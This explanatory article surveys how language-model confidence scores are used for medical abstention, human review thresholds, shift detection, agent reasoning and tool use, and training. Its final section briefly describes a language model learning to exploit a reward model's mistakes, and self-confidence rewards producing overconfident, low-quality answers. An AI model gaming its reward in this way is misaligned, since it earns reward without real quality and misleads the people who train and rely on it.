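Stated confidence has worked as a filter in one medical task and failed in another. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, a model made 886,788 judgements about whether articles reported required details. It stated high confidence in about 91% of them. Macro F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) was 0.95 for these judgements and 0.31 for those with medium confidence. The high-confidence judgements were 92% accurate, so keeping only those would still leave roughly 64,000 errors. In *Patient-Facing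 Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy never exceeded 0.124. Grok gave 69% of its answers the maximum score of 10, and GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a 9, which left few usable thresholds.

Letting the model decide when to abstain is not a safe substitute for using a score. Physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) abstained more often as questions got harder, while the models rarely abstained. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that neither larger models nor instruction tuning consistently improved abstention on medical multiple-choice questions.

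### How much human review a score saves

Small differences in ranking can change the amount of review a system needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold went to a reviewer. The accuracy of the combined system is

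R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers released, a their accuracy and h the accuracy of the reviewed cases, which they assumed to be 90%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. Meeting a 76% accuracy target for the combined system required reviewing 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence ranked its answers better, with an AUROC of 0.681 compared with 0.601 for GPT-5.4. Each AUROC is based on 375 cases and has a margin of error of about 0.06, so part of the difference between the two AUROCs may be chance.

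To leave a margin, Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that reached 81% on one half of the cases, then tested them on the other half. By the formula above, picking cases at random would require review of about 48% of them for either system. Picking them by stated confidence therefore reduced the share reviewed by about 19 percentage points with Sonnet 5 and 9 with GPT-5.4.

Across all the targets tested, 95% of thresholds chosen with the margin passed the second test, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. Coarse scores caused a different problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five distinct values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a reviewer.

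The assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time is the weakest part of the calculation, because they receive harder cases than average. Sonnet 5's threshold would still meet the target if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but for GPT-5.4's threshold they would have to be right at least 81% of the time.

Reviewers may also behave differently when they know that a model has declined to answer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. An AI that was not a language model predicted which of three conditions each patient had. When its predictions were wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 50% of the time if they saw the prediction, compared with 62% without AI. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" restored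 part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they did without AI.

This experiment tested selective answering under favourable conditions, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, whereas a real score would miss some. A team estimating h should therefore measure it with the actual message on the screen, and count missed treatments separately from unnecessary ones.

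Referring doubtful answers to a larger model avoids relying on how people react, but it doesn't always save money. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fanconi and van der Schaar in which referral based on confidence had no cost advantage on medical questions. For teams that do use this approach, a simple score may be enough. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) detected no difference between using top probability and using a learned rule to select which answers to pass on. Any difference in combined accuracy was probably below half a percentage point.

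### Adding the option to ask

Letting a model request more information instead of abstaining helps only if it does so in the right cases. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B on 50 synthetic patients, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence for each. The model could diagnose or abstain in one condition, and could diagnose, defer to a clinician or request one more item of evidence in the other.

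The option to ask prevented 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses, but it also prevented 43 of the 105 correct ones. It turned some abstentions into diagnoses, some correct and some wrong. In total, correct diagnoses fell from 105 to 78 and wrong ones from 32 to 30, so accuracy among the diagnoses dropped from 77% to 72%.

Some of this loss comes from the test's rules, which recorded no diagnosis in the 25 of 200 cases where Qwen requested more evidence after it had already received everything. The quality of its requests was also a problem. Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after receiving the item it had chosen, compared with 57.1% after a random item, but its diagnoses were no more accurate. The difference of 10.5 percentage points is uncertain, as is any conclusion from 50 synthetic patients.

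### When the questions change

A threshold chosen on past questions is not guaranteed to work on new ones. Saeed and colleagues tested this with small models that choose from a list of options, as in routing customer messages. They changed the subject, how often each option was correct, or the list of options, and included requests that no option fitted.

With a target of at most 10% errors among released answers, conformal sets exceeded the target in 9 to 14 of 27 tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to conformal prediction, which does not guarantee an error rate among released answers. A threshold on the highest option probability, certified with Learn-then-Test, exceeded the target in 5 to 15 tests. The best method applied the same certification to a learned score that combined several uncertainty signals, and it exceeded the target in 3 to 5 tests. The certification accepts a 10%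 chance of failure, so this is close to the roughly three failures it would allow even if the questions did not change.

Saeed and colleagues trained and certified the learned score partly on two datasets that differed from the model's usual tasks. This gave it an advantage, because the threshold already allowed for some unfamiliar questions. A team can do the same, but Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes nobody has seen.

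Monitoring can reveal some changes early. For multiple-choice questions, one test compared how often the model chose each option with its usual frequency, and detected 95% to 99% of changes in how often each option was correct. Detectors based on confidence or hidden states missed those changes. Free text has no options to count, but a team can estimate the error rate by labeling a random sample of released answers. With 200 labels and a true error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

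### Steering reasoning and tool use

Zhang and colleagues' survey covers how software can also act on a score while the model is still working. For example, when several reasoning chains vote on an answer, the software can weight each chain's vote by its confidence. If two chains reach 42 with a confidence of 0.4 each and a third reaches 44 with 0.9, the weighted vote picks 44, by 0.9 to 0.8, even though the majority reached 42.

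Weighted voting needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Taubenfeld and colleagues showing that scores with good overall calibration often fail to do this. For example, Score A is constant, so it would give all three chains the same weight.

A system can also use uncertainty to decide how much computation to spend. UnCert-CoT measures uncertainty at the start of each new line of code and has the model reason in writing only if the uncertainty passes a threshold. This simple method is easy to add but depends heavily on the threshold. MUR tracks uncertainty across many steps and spends more computation where it stays high. The survey reports that MUR cut computation by more than half and improved accuracy. Methods that have a model go back and correct doubtful steps can get stuck in loops.

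For tool use, the simplest design drafts an answer, measures its uncertainty and calls a search engine only if the uncertainty is high. Other systems train the model to identify questions it can't answer reliably, which takes more work at the start but needs no fixed threshold. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of these methods decide whether to call a tool but not how to handle a wrong result. A false web page can raise a model's confidence, so the uncertainty score needs to cover the source as well as the answer.

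They also criticise benchmarks for measuring how well a score predicts errors rather than whether acting on it improves results. A fair test would run the same agent in two ways, using the score to decide when to search and searching the same number of times at random moments. If both do equally well, any gain came from searching more, not from using the score to time the searches.

### Why scores for steps don't give a score for the task

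An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, such as searching, writing a file or sending a message. If each step is correct 95% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, a 20-step task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Errors are rarely independent, though, and calibrated step scores don't show how the errors cluster. If a model attempts 100 tasks of 20 steps each, scores every step at 0.95, and gets 100 of the 2,000 steps wrong, its scores are perfectly calibrated. But 95 tasks succeed if the wrong steps fill five whole tasks, and none succeed if every task has one wrong step.

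Later steps can also look safe because they follow consistently from an early mistake. An agent might pick a flight on the wrong date with 70% confidence and then complete nine booking steps at 99% each. The average confidence is 96%, even though the first step had a 30% chance of being wrong. Multiplying the scores gives 64%, which is more realistic here but too low for tasks where the agent can notice and repair a mistake, for example when a program it wrote fails its tests.

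Zhang and colleagues describe two methods for combining uncertainty across steps. SAUP adds up the uncertainty of each step and gives more weight to the steps that matter most in context, but someone has to define those weights for each kind of task. UProp separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. This requires estimating mutual information, which usually takes many samples. As a simpler start, the survey recommends keeping a running total of uncertainty and comparing it with a limit before any expensive or irreversible action.

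That recommendation fits the cost rule, because an error in a draft message does little harm until the agent sends it. The limit still has to come from labelled tasks rather than labelled steps, and completed tasks take longer to collect. In systems with several agents, one agent may also pass on a guess that the next treats as a fact. Sending the score with the message would help only if the receiving agent uses it.

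### Scores as training targets

Developers also use uncertainty while training models. In training on human feedback, a reward model predicts how much people would like an answer, and the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some reward models therefore predict a range of rewards. If one answer has an expected reward of 8 with a standard deviation of 3, and another has 7 with 0.5, subtracting one standard deviation leaves 5 and 6.5. The language model then gets a higher reward for the second answer, whose predicted reward is less uncertain.

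A riskier approach, which requires no labels, rewards the model for its own confidence. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which this method improved reasoning, but they warn that it can reinforce errors and produce overconfident, low-quality answers. They give no experiment that measures how often this happens.

Training can raise a model's accuracy while making agreement between its samples useless for detecting errors. Suppose that on 70% of questions a model's most common answer is right and appears in 80% of samples. On the other 30%, its most common answer is wrong and appears in 60% of samples, with the right answer in the remaining 40%. Before training, a random sample is correct 68% of the time, and agreement separates the two groups of questions perfectly. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but agreement is 100% on every question,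 whether the answer is right or wrong.

Training with a Brier penalty avoids this incentive but requires labelled answers. A team that buys a model usually can't find out which kind of reward its developer used, but it can detect the effect by retesting the score on labelled answers each time the developer releases a new version.
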